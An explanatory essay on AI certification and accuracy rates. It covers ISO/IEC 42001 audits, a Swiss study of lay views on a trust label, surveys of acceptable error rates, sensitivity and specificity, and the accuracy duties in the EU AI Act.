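# Should certified AI systems have to state and meet an accuracy rate?

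## What an AI certificate is, and what an accuracy rate is

An artificial intelligence (AI) certificate is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a product, a process or an organisation meets a set of written requirements. Most of the requirements now in use concern how a company manages its risks and keeps its records, and a company can meet them without anyone outside learning its system's error rate. Most certificates do not state how often a system is right, which a hospital manager buying software that reads chest X-rays, or a patient whose X-ray it reads, will probably want to know. One of the twelve lay people interviewed for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) wanted a label to show that a system had been "99% correct" and not 80%.

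### Who certifies, and what they look at

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes many of those requirements as standards, but it does not certify anyone or let anyone use its logo in connection with a certificate. Separate certification bodies, many of them private companies, do the audits and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers work to international standards, although a certifier may legally operate without accreditation.

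*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever a certificate is about its "object". The "assessor" examines the object, the "certifier" issues the certificate, and the "audience" relies on it. One body may be both assessor and certifier. A company may also certify itself, which creates a conflict of interest. It is useful to find out what the object was, because it is often not the thing the audience is considering.

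The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards. Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now hold certificates for it, Anda Bologa writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). ISO (2023) describes it as a management-system standard, a way of handling AI risks across an organisation rather than looking at the details of particular AI applications.

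*ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a service description from the certifier ERM CVS, sets out how the audit works. The certifier and the company first agree on the scope. A single department can count as the "organisation", according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, including the company's method for assessing AI risks and its account of who is responsible for what. In stage 2 they check whether the company does what the documents describe, by examining its risk controls, the evidence of ongoing monitoring, and how it responded when a system changed or something went wrong. Shorter surveillance audits follow, and after three years the certifier repeats the full assessment.

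An auditor may well find accuracy figures in the monitoring records, but the process, as ERM CVS describes it, does not require those figures to be good or to appear on the certificate. The company tells prospective customers that certification does not guarantee "specific AI performance outcomes".

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. It shows that the organisation follows set procedures, not how well any one product performs. A product certificate covers one particular system, which is closer to what the patient wants, but it may not rest on a performance test. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) lists three possible bases for certifying an AI system: measured bounds on its performance, a judgement of how well its output helps a person decide, and documentation of its intended use. Only measured bounds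 would give the patient a number. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also separates certification with technical testing from certification on documents alone, and examines what the testing reveals that the documents can miss.

Even when a certified product has been tested, the result may be hard to find. In January 2023, Fehr, Citro and colleagues looked up 14 radiology AI products in a medium-to-high risk class (*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, 2024). All carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The researchers found at least partial public performance results for ten. Only four of the 14 were in the EU's device database, and their entries contained no documentation of how the products had been tested. The researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website and left out paywalled articles, so they may have missed some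 figures, but a patient would be unlikely to search harder.

### What the holder may claim

Certifiers have rules to stop companies from passing off one kind of certificate as another. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, allows its mark for certified products on a product and its retail packaging, but forbids its management-system mark on either. Amtivo, another certifier, tells clients not to use a management-system certificate to endorse products. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, said in *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) that a milk bottle may carry a written statement, provided the statement refers to the management system and not to the milk.

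These rules suit bottled goods better than software, which mostly has no packaging. Bureau Veritas permits the management-system mark on websites, in brochures and in advertising, which is where buyers of AI see it. A managing director at the certifier BSI said that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "provides reassurance to stakeholders that AI is being used safely and responsibly", which a lay reader could easily take to mean that the product works well. The formal meaning is much narrower. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the definition from ISO's vocabulary standard, under which a statement of conformity conveys assurance that the specified requirements have been met and is not in itself a legal guarantee. If the requirements contain no accuracy figure, the assurance does not cover accuracy.

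### What an accuracy rate is

"Right 95% of the time" sounds like one number, but there are several it could be. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 people for an illness. A slower and more reliable examination, the reference standard, later establishes who was really ill. (The figures are invented.)

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| System raises no alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
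| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is the share of all answers that are right. The system was right about 90 ill people and 9,405 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 9,495 out of 10,000, or 94.95%.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds. Here it found 90 out of 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It missed the other ten ill people, so its miss rate is 10%.

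Specificity is the share of healthy people the system does not flag, which here is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The 495 it did flag are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

The base rate is how common the illness is among the people tested, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Medical writers call it prevalence. It is a fact about the people and not about the system, yet it affects the accuracy figure, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate:

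accuracy = (sensitivity × base rate) + (specificity × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.009 + 0.9405 = 0.9495. Nearly all of the 94.95% comes from healthy people whom the system correctly classified as healthy. If half of those tested had been ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 92.5%. MedCalc's *Sensitivity, Specificity and Predictive Values* treats sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test that do not depend on prevalence.

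This may be why medical evaluators tend to avoid a single accuracy figure. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, calls sensitivity and specificity "the standard measures of accuracy". So a doctor who asks a salesperson about a system's accuracy may expect two numbers but be given only one.

The two numbers also depend on a setting, so they can change even when the software stays the same. Many systems of this kind calculate a score and raise an alarm if it is above a cut-off, called the operating point. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose the hospital lowers the cut-off, and the system now finds 95 of the 100 ill people but wrongly flags 990 healthy ones. Its accuracy falls to 90.05%. If the hospital instead raises the cut-off, so that the system finds only 80 ill people and wrongly flags 198 healthy ones, accuracy rises to 97.82%,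 although the system misses twice as many ill people as it did at the start.

The 94.95% is a benchmark accuracy if the 10,000 people were records in a fixed test set, and a field accuracy if they were patients at a working clinic. The two can differ a good deal. For some systems, such as chatbots, drawing up the table takes work because somebody must first decide what counts as a right answer. AIQI Consortium points to existing standards for evaluating performance and expects further drafts on measures for particular fields, including the detection of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

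### Measuring, publishing and meeting a minimum

People who say certified AI should have to be accurate may be asking for any of three things. They may want somebody to measure the system's accuracy rate, the company to publish that rate (which makes it a stated rate), or the system to reach a minimum rate before it is certified or sold. A rule can impose any one of these duties on a company without the other two.

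ISO/IEC 42001 requires little more than measurement. According to CEPA, a company must monitor performance and respond to problems, but the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers. A company could find that its system misses ten in every hundred ill people, record this, deal with it under its own procedures, and keep the certificate without disclosing the figure.

A consumer-protection rule could require publication alone. Sellers would have to print on the label whatever accuracy figure they hold, or the words "not tested" if they have none. They would not have to run a test, and a system that misses four cases in ten could stay on the market as long as its label was honest.

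A regulator could set a minimum accuracy rate without requiring anyone to state it. For example, a health ministry could test every screening product on its own collection of X-rays, reject any with a sensitivity below 85%, and keep the scores confidential. The ministry would have to measure sensitivity to enforce its rule, but the makers would not have to measure or publish anything. The system in the table, at 90%, and another at 99% would both pass, and a patient could not tell them apart.

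A patient who asks how often a system is right wants its accuracy rate published. A required minimum does more for people who never ask, or who have no choice about which system the hospital uses. But the minimum has to apply to a particular rate, and it matters a lot which one. If the requirement were 95%, the system in the table would narrowly fail on accuracy, narrowly pass on specificity, and clearly fail on sensitivity. Its maker could also get it to pass on accuracy by raising the cut-off as above, but it would then miss ten more patients.

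Specialists disagree about how much weight certificates should give to results. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue that certification should rest on independently verified outcomes in real use, including benefit to people as well as performance. Cihon and colleagues would emphasise governance criteria that keep their value as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria over time.

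## What lay people ask a certificate to tell them

Scharowski et al. held twelve interviews in Switzerland and then surveyed 302 people. They showed lay people a real certification label and asked what they liked about it and where it fell short. One interviewee wanted a label to show that a system had been "99% correct". The study is the most direct evidence that lay people want an accuracy rate, although only a few participants raised the point.

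### The label in the Swiss study

Scharowski et al. used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label, rather than designing one for AI. It belongs to the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, and companies can earn it for apps, chatbots and other digital services. *Digital Trust Label Certification*, a service page from the certifier SGS, describes the label as suited to services that share sensitive data or make automated decisions. Some AI systems fit that description, but the label covers digital services in general.

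At the time of the study, the label had 35 criteria in four groups. Twelve concerned security, such as encrypting data as it travels, and eight concerned data protection. Nine concerned reliability, mostly keeping the service running, and six concerned "fair user interaction", which included treating all users equally. Companies apply voluntarily, and outside auditors check the service against the criteria. A committee of auditing experts then reviews the auditors' report, and the company must fix any failings before it gets the label, which lasts three years. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *2023 digital trust criteria catalogue* (2023) requires a service to fulfil every criterion.

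*A label for digital responsibility*, an announcement from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the drafting of the criteria, quotes the foundation's president comparing the Digital Trust Label to both an organic label and a nutrition table. An organic label is either on the packet or not, while a nutrition table has numbers that a shopper can compare. On accuracy, the Digital Trust Label works like the organic label and gives no figures to compare.

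The Swiss Digital Initiative's *2024 Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) reprints the older wording of criterion 35, which required companies using AI-based algorithms to have "specific mechanisms to assess their robustness, resilience, and accuracy" and to let users ask for a person to review the algorithm's output. A company therefore had to measure accuracy somehow, but it did not have to publish the result or reach any particular figure. When the foundation expanded the list to 43 criteria in June 2024, it added duties to tell users where the AI might be unreliable and to have a policy for improving accuracy, but it did not add a required accuracy figure.

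The interviewees probably never read criterion 35. One of them spoke of "these four points", which suggests they were judging the four headings and their short explanations.

### What the twelve interviewees said

The researchers wanted people who had heard of AI but had not worked with it. They asked candidates to describe AI or give an example, and accepted "robots" but not "E.T. the alien". Ten of the final twelve participants were women. Five were students, and the others included a waitress, a bike messenger, a dancer and a retired teacher. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

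Most of the worries interviewees raised about AI were about who would hold their data, whether someone might steal or misuse it, and whether a company would pass it on. The label addressed these worries well, and interviewees saw its security and data protection criteria as the minimum they would accept before using an AI system.

Accuracy came up when participants discussed what the label left out. A psychology student suggested adding a criterion that an AI had "been used enough times" and had been 99% correct "rather than 80%". Taken literally, this criterion would require a minimum accuracy rate, not just a published one, and "used enough times" seems to mean accuracy in actual use. But the student made the suggestion in passing during a long conversation, and it would be a mistake to base a policy on one person's wording.

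The same student liked the label because it gave a non-expert "proof" that experts had tested the system. The 99% would have supplemented the experts' judgement rather than replaced it.

Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy measures could produce "blind trust" in AI systems. Scharowski et al. do not say how many, but the number must be small because they interviewed only twelve people.

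Interviewees also complained about vague wording. The retired teacher objected that words like "fair" are subjective, unlike natural science, "where you calculate and then there's a result". A student of linguistics and literature dismissed the four points as "all blah blah blah". The researchers compared what interviewees expected each heading to cover with its actual definition. The definition matched the expectations of eleven of the twelve interviewees for security, nine for data protection, eight for reliability, and only two for "fair user interaction".

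Interviewees also wanted to know who had created the label, how the auditors weighted the criteria, and whether the auditors had financial ties to the companies they audited.

### What the survey measured

For the survey, a market research agency recruited a sample that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the label and asked respondents to repeat the ratings for an AI that had earned it.

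| Average rating (0 to 100) | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

These effects are small to medium. Respondents trusted labelled AI in high-stakes uses less than unlabelled AI in low-stakes uses.

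Of the respondents, 81.1% would rather use an AI that had the label, but only 55.3% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. Another 20.9% said it did not, and 23.8% said they could not tell. The survey, as the paper describes it, had no question about accuracy, so the 20.9% may have had something other than a missing accuracy rate in mind. Respondents also rated reliability the least important of the four groups, at 77 out of 100 against 88 for security. That is only weak evidence of indifference to accuracy, since the label's reliability criteria had little to do with whether answers were right or wrong.

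The same people gave both sets of ratings in one 15-minute sitting, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and raised their scores. Scharowski et al. recommend that future studies show different labels to different groups. They disclose that the Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation that owns the label, paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, and say it had no part in the design or analysis.

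The study's most important gap on accuracy rates is that no participant saw a label that stated one. A label reading "99% correct" might have raised trust further, and one reading "80% correct" might have lowered it below the score for no label. Other researchers have run experiments on how people act once they see a rate.

### Who checks, and what they check

Labels may not raise trust in general. In an online study of "trust seals" for AI, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that the seals mostly made no difference. They raised trust only among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) agrees with the Swiss research, reporting that certification labels increase people's adoption of AI by increasing their trust.

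Wischnewski and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from a seal. Participants most wanted verification of the AI system, yet they understood verification seals least. An accuracy rate might help, because "right in 95 cases out of 100" is easier to grasp than "verified", but this is only a guess. People can want someone competent to check a system without wanting to see the score, just as most airline passengers want the plane inspected but have no interest in the inspection report.

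In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) asked 203 people in Germany to judge certificates for high-risk and low-risk uses of AI. They used conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a product at once to work out from people's answers how much each feature matters. For high-risk uses, participants found a certificate more trustworthy if it covered the application itself than if it covered the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, certifying the management system seemed to work best.

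This is awkward for current practice because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, and participants found that kind of certificate less convincing when the risk was high. However, the experiments measured how trustworthy each certificate seemed, and a certificate for the application need not include an accuracy rate.

Kahdan and colleagues' participants cared most about who issued the certificate. They gave moderate weight to how often the certifier repeated the check and which criteria it used, and almost no weight to self-certification. In an online experiment, Blösser and Weihrauch (*A consumer perspective of AI certification*) found that consumers approved most of certification by government, and preferred non-profit bodies to for-profit ones. In the Swiss survey, 48.7% of answers named government as the body that should award the label, 37.4% named a non-governmental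 organisation and 5.3% a company. Many bodies that now issue AI certificates are private companies.

A lay participant in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a study that designed a short summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, similarly wanted the summary to tell people "right away how safe the product is and who certified it". Safety is broader than accuracy, and this participant did not ask for a percentage.

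### How much error people say they would accept

If a certificate required a minimum accuracy rate, somebody would have to decide how high to set it. Several researchers have asked people how many errors they would tolerate.

The largest of these studies, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), surveyed 3,086 people from private households across Germany. Respondents imagined 100 people who really were insolvent, then estimated how many of them Schufa, the German credit agency, would wrongly assess as solvent, and gave the highest number of such mistakes they would find acceptable. They also answered questions about false alarms, and similar questions about predicting whether an offender would reoffend, whether a job applicant was suitable, and whether a person's behaviour was healthy.

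On average, respondents thought that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, and hardly anyone believed the algorithms were perfect. The error rate they would accept was 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their estimate, depending on the task and the type of error.

Rebitschek and colleagues then compared these guesses with the algorithms' real performance on two of the four tasks. They found no reliable public figures for the other two, job suitability and health behaviour. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which sums up a system's sensitivity and specificity across all operating points. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. COMPAS, an algorithm for predicting reoffending, scores 0.68, and 61% of respondents thought it did better. The paper's title fits the credit-scoring results less well, because respondents' guesses averaged 0.80,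 close to the 0.81 that Schufa reports, with 45.5% too optimistic and 33% too pessimistic.

Survey answers like these would make a poor basis for a minimum rate. In a group of 1,000 consumers, about 21 default on a loan within a year. At the average error rates that respondents accepted, the algorithm would catch 20 of the 21 but also flag 58 of the 979 who pay their debts, so about three-quarters of the people it flagged would be reliable payers. Probably few respondents had this in mind when they answered.

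People's circumstances also affected what they would accept. Respondents who had been out of work in the past ten years were more tolerant of an algorithm that passed unsuitable job applicants. Wealthier respondents accepted fewer errors in credit scoring. In predicting reoffending, respondents were slightly less willing to accept misses than false alarms, but an offender who was not going to reoffend would care far more about false alarms. Because the public does not have a single view, a regulator would have to choose between these interests.

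The evidence is mixed on whether people forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between the errors respondents would accept from algorithms and from human experts. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, found that participants were much more forgiving of radiologists. They thought a missed cancer devastating in either case, but they could understand a radiologist's mistake because people make mistakes. Most expected technology in healthcare to make none, a standard no screening system could meet, and asked what the point of using AI was otherwise. Two of the women argued more practically that an AI's errors are systematic and could affect a great many patients, while one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day.

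Hospital staff can be just as strict. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that when a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis, it got the first patient wrong. They polled colleagues at a morning conference, and the 44 people whose answers they analysed would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but 6.8% from AI. The respondents were radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators, and most knew a fair amount about AI, so the poll is weak evidence about lay people. It does show that people can set a very demanding limit without meaning to. The system had made errors in 13% of cases in an outside test, and earlier research had found human error rates of 10% to 14% on the same task. The AI would have missed the 6.8% limit by a wide margin, and many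 human readers would have struggled to meet the 11.3% limit.

Patients with macular disease, an eye condition, gave a different answer in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*. They ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was double-checked, and cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision or checked it. Some of them still wrote in their comments that doctors should not use AI at all.

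Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Rebitschek and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to questions about either algorithms or experts, so nobody had to compare the two on those tasks. The Copenhagen staff answered the question about humans and then the one about AI, an order that encourages people to give AI a different number.

In all these studies except the Swedish one, researchers showed people error rates and asked for their reactions. The results show that people care about errors when a researcher brings them up, but not that they would look for a rate on a certificate. The Swiss interviews remain the better evidence on that question.

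### Why ask for a number?

The Swiss interviewees' reason was that performance figures help people decide when they can trust an AI and when they must question it. Their fear of blind trust reflects the same concern. A single overall rate would only partly meet this need. A patient who knows that a system is right 95% of the time knows to keep some doubt, but not whether to doubt a particular result. Separate rates for different kinds of patient would help more, as would a plain warning about where the system does badly.

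A rate would also let people compare products, though the interviewees support this more indirectly. They liked the idea of a label setting standards for comparing services, and "99% rather than 80%" is a comparison, but nobody in the published quotations asks for accuracy rates to choose between products. Professionals argue for comparison more explicitly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* calls for an indicator of how trustworthy a system is, so that companies can compete on it, and a developer in *Impact Assessment Card* suggested star ratings.

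Lay people do respond to graded labels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) presented 100 members of the public with fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light-style label showing a level of trustworthiness from low to high. The higher the level, the more participants trusted the product, the more willing they were to use it, and the more money they thought it was worth. The label combined several aspects of trustworthiness into one level and gave no accuracy rate, so the study doesn't show whether accuracy is what people would most like to see graded.

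Another plausible reason is that a number seems easier to check than a claim of fairness. This is an interpretation, since the retired teacher who contrasted fairness with calculation never mentioned accuracy, and Scharowski et al. treat vague criteria and missing performance figures as separate problems. Lay people cannot check an accuracy rate any more than a fairness claim without the test cases, the right answers and access to the system. They would have to trust whoever ran the test, which may be why it mattered so much to Kahdan and colleagues' participants who the certifier was.

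Scharowski et al. add a reason for publishing accuracy measures that they do not attribute to any participant. An ordinary certification label can mark a good product but not a bad one, because a product without a label may have failed the audit or its maker may never have applied. Published accuracy measures could expose the bad ones. In Pfeuffer's results, participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling one, which suggests that the maker of a poor system loses little by staying out of a voluntary scheme. Printing accuracy rates on certificates would not expose that system, because it would have no certificate. The duty to publish would have to cover uncertified systems too.

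## What certification schemes check

Suppose a software company sells a tool that screens job applications. The tool reads each CV, scores it against the job advertisement and gives the recruiter a shortlist. Before launch, the company ran the tool on 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters had already sorted, and it agreed with the recruiters on 92% of them. On the 300 applications from people with foreign qualifications, it agreed on only 84%. (Both the company and its figures are imaginary.)

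A rejected applicant would probably like to know both numbers. Whether anyone outside the company learns them depends on which scheme the company follows.

A company could measure the 92% at any of several stages. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools operate, based on work with a bank's software and compliance staff. The software extracts facts from the CV and the job description, turns them into lists of numbers, scores how closely the two match, and ranks the applicants. A person in the HR department then makes the final decision. The tool could overlook a job on the CV because of an unusual page layout, or it could read everything correctly and still rank people badly. "92% accurate" might therefore mean only that the software reads job titles well.

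Hiring also has no equivalent of the slower, more reliable medical examination that establishes who was really ill, because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Agreement with recruiters is a substitute, but by that measure the tool is right whenever it repeats a recruiter's mistake.

### The management-system certificate

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company submits its procedures and records, and outside auditors check that staff follow the procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

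The auditors may well see both figures in the test report. What they do next depends largely on the company's own procedures. If those procedures require a fix whenever one group's result falls more than five points below the average, the auditors should ask what the company did about the 84%. Without such a rule, they have less reason to ask. The audit that ERM CVS describes does not include running the tool on CVs supplied by the auditors.

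At the end of the process, the public sees that the company holds a certificate. A large employer considering the tool can ask for the test report and refuse to sign a contract without it. A job applicant has no such leverage and usually does not know which tool the employer uses.

### The assessment catalogue

An assessment catalogue is a structured list of what to examine in one particular AI application, so it is used to assess the CV tool, not the company. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known example. It was written at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, and the German version was published in 2021. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

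The work starts with a profile of the application, which covers what it does, where its makers intend people to use it, and how it is built. For each dimension there is then an analysis of how much protection people need. A CV tool can cost somebody a job, so it would presumably need a good deal under fairness. Each dimension has one or more risk areas, and each risk area has the same four steps:

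1. Analyse the risks and set objectives.
2. Choose criteria for deciding whether the application meets the objectives.
3. List the measures taken, under four headings: the data, the AI component, the software around it, and its operation.
4. Reach an overall assessment of that risk area.

The assessor sums up each dimension and finally weighs all six together.

The 92% would fall under reliability, which the catalogue divides into ordinary performance, robustness to disturbed inputs, catching errors, and handling uncertainty. The 84% would fall under fairness. A company would struggle to show reliability without test results, so the assessor should at least see both numbers. But the assessor could either accept the company's own test report or insist on rerunning the test with fresh applications, and a rerun is worth much more to an applicant.

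The catalogue sets no single pass mark for all AI. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that quality criteria depend heavily on context, so the automated analysis of job applications needs different treatment from image recognition that checks car bodies. In practice, this probably means that the company proposes a target, say 90% agreement with recruiters, and the assessor judges whether its reasons are good. The target is a kind of minimum rate, but it is specific to one product, so a job applicant could not use it to compare two tools.

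Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the catalogue as an assessment method for developers and auditors. It does not provide a public label, and the company and its assessor decide whether anyone else sees the result.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, a European Union law adopted in 2024, is compulsory, unlike the other two schemes. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

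The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant is neither, although the Act gives some rights to people affected by such systems.

#### What the company must do about accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act does not define what level is appropriate. The provider has to judge this against the system's intended purpose, the foreseeable risks and the general state of the art, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the judgement involves values as well as measurement.

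In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission defined "accuracy" broadly, as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It said this should not be confused with statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which is only one possible measure. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, give two examples of how the right measure might vary. A provider of skin cancer software might focus on missing as few cancers as possible, while a provider of software that filters job applications would probably pay special attention to disadvantages for protected groups.

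Article 9 requires the company to test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the company has defined beforehand. Some researchers have proposed compulsory statistical tests that would leave the company less freedom.

The results then go into two documents. One is the instructions for use, which accompany the product. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics there. Article 13 specifies that this is the level the provider has tested and validated and the deployer can expect. It also requires the instructions to include performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate". In the example, the employer would read that the tool agrees with recruiters on 92% of applications. The employer should also read about the 84%, although the company could argue that including it is not "appropriate".

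The other document is the technical documentation, a longer file for the authorities. In it, Annex IV of the Act requires the company to name its metrics and explain why they suit this system. The company also has to give the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom employers will use the tool. That wording would make it difficult to leave out the 84%.

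Frohnapfel and colleagues read "specific persons" more literally, as a reason to examine performance for each individual. Their argument starts from the fact that a developer can usually build many models with about the same overall accuracy that disagree about particular people. An applicant whom one model rejects might have got through with another that is just as accurate. They propose a "conflict ratio", which is the share of models on the losing side when all of them vote on one person:

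conflict ratio = (number of models in the minority) ÷ (total number of models)

If 120 of 200 similar models would reject an applicant and 80 would shortlist them, the ratio is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4. A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means they split evenly. In a trial on artificial data with known ratios, Frohnapfel and colleagues came close to the true values with only 200 models trained on resampled data. They suggest that providers give deployers a way to calculate the ratio for everyone the system judges, so that a recruiter could review applicants on whom the models are almost evenly split.

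An applicant would learn more from this than from the 92%, because it concerns their own case. They still would not know whether the decision was right, since 200 models can all make the same mistake. It is also unclear whether the law requires this. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing which individuals to examine, and say their proposal goes beyond deployers' current obligations. The more natural reading is that the company must report on groups. In practice, a company that builds its tool on a rented language model cannot retrain that model 200 times, though it could vary other parts of the tool.

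Renting a model also complicates the ordinary paperwork. Punzi and colleagues examined the case of a recruitment company that builds on another supplier's general-purpose model. The recruitment company must still comply with the high-risk rules, but the supplier holds much of the technical information and may keep it secret. The company can measure how often the finished tool agrees with recruiters, but it may struggle to explain why the tool does worse on foreign qualifications, or to notice that the supplier has changed the model and the old figures no longer apply.

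#### Who checks

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that in most cases providers may assess their own compliance. Some systems, including many AI medical devices, must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. The provider of a recruitment tool instead uses "internal control" under Article 43. It checks its own quality-management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

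So nobody outside the company has to test the CV-screening tool before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities can step in afterwards, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, so a company that invents its 92% accuracy figure takes a real risk. But an authority needs a reason to investigate, and wrongful rejections are hard to notice because applicants cannot easily tell a software error from a strong field of candidates.

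#### What the applicant sees

Under the Act, the accuracy figures go to the employer and the authorities. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions has a right to an explanation from the deployer. That explanation only has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, so an employer could answer fully without mentioning an error rate.

Applicants may be able to find the 92% through the Act's EU database of high-risk systems, most of which is open to the public. Annex VIII of the 2024 text includes electronic instructions for use among the things a provider must enter for a system such as this one, and if providers comply, the figure would be in those instructions. An applicant would still need to know the product's name, find the entry and read a manual written for recruiters. Entries may also be missing, as they were for most of the radiology products that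 Fehr and colleagues looked up in the EU's medical device database. Still, this would be a form of publication, which is more than the other two schemes require.

#### When the rules apply

None of this binds the company yet. The rules for recruitment tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", that postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

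The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. National governments had also been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess providers.

### The standards that are supposed to fill in the detail

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these for the AI Act. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities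 must show that the system breaks the law.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality-management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It was still the only one when the European Parliament's researchers updated their timeline a week later.

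EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both management standards for AI, but they are not interchangeable. The European Commission says it asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality-management system the EU AI Act requires. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work, but it gets no presumption of conformity with the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 gets that presumption for how it manages quality, but not for whether its tool is accurate enough.

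The accuracy standard is further behind, and its numbering has changed, which could mislead anyone looking for it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, like other writers before mid-2026, refer to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" (the "pr" marks a draft). By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed Part 2 as covering transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still has the old title for Part 2, but the summary below it describes transparency. The page lists a draft dated January 2027.

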